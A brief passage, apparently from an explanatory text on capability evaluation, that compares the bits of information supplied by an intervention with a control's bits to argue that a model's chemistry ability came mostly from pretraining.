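The score and bit count need to be compared with the control. In the example, the model passed 58% with at most 6,000 bits, while the control needed 2 million bits to reach that score. The intervention therefore supplied at most 0.3% of what the control needed, which is good evidence that most of the ability came from pretraining on chemistry.
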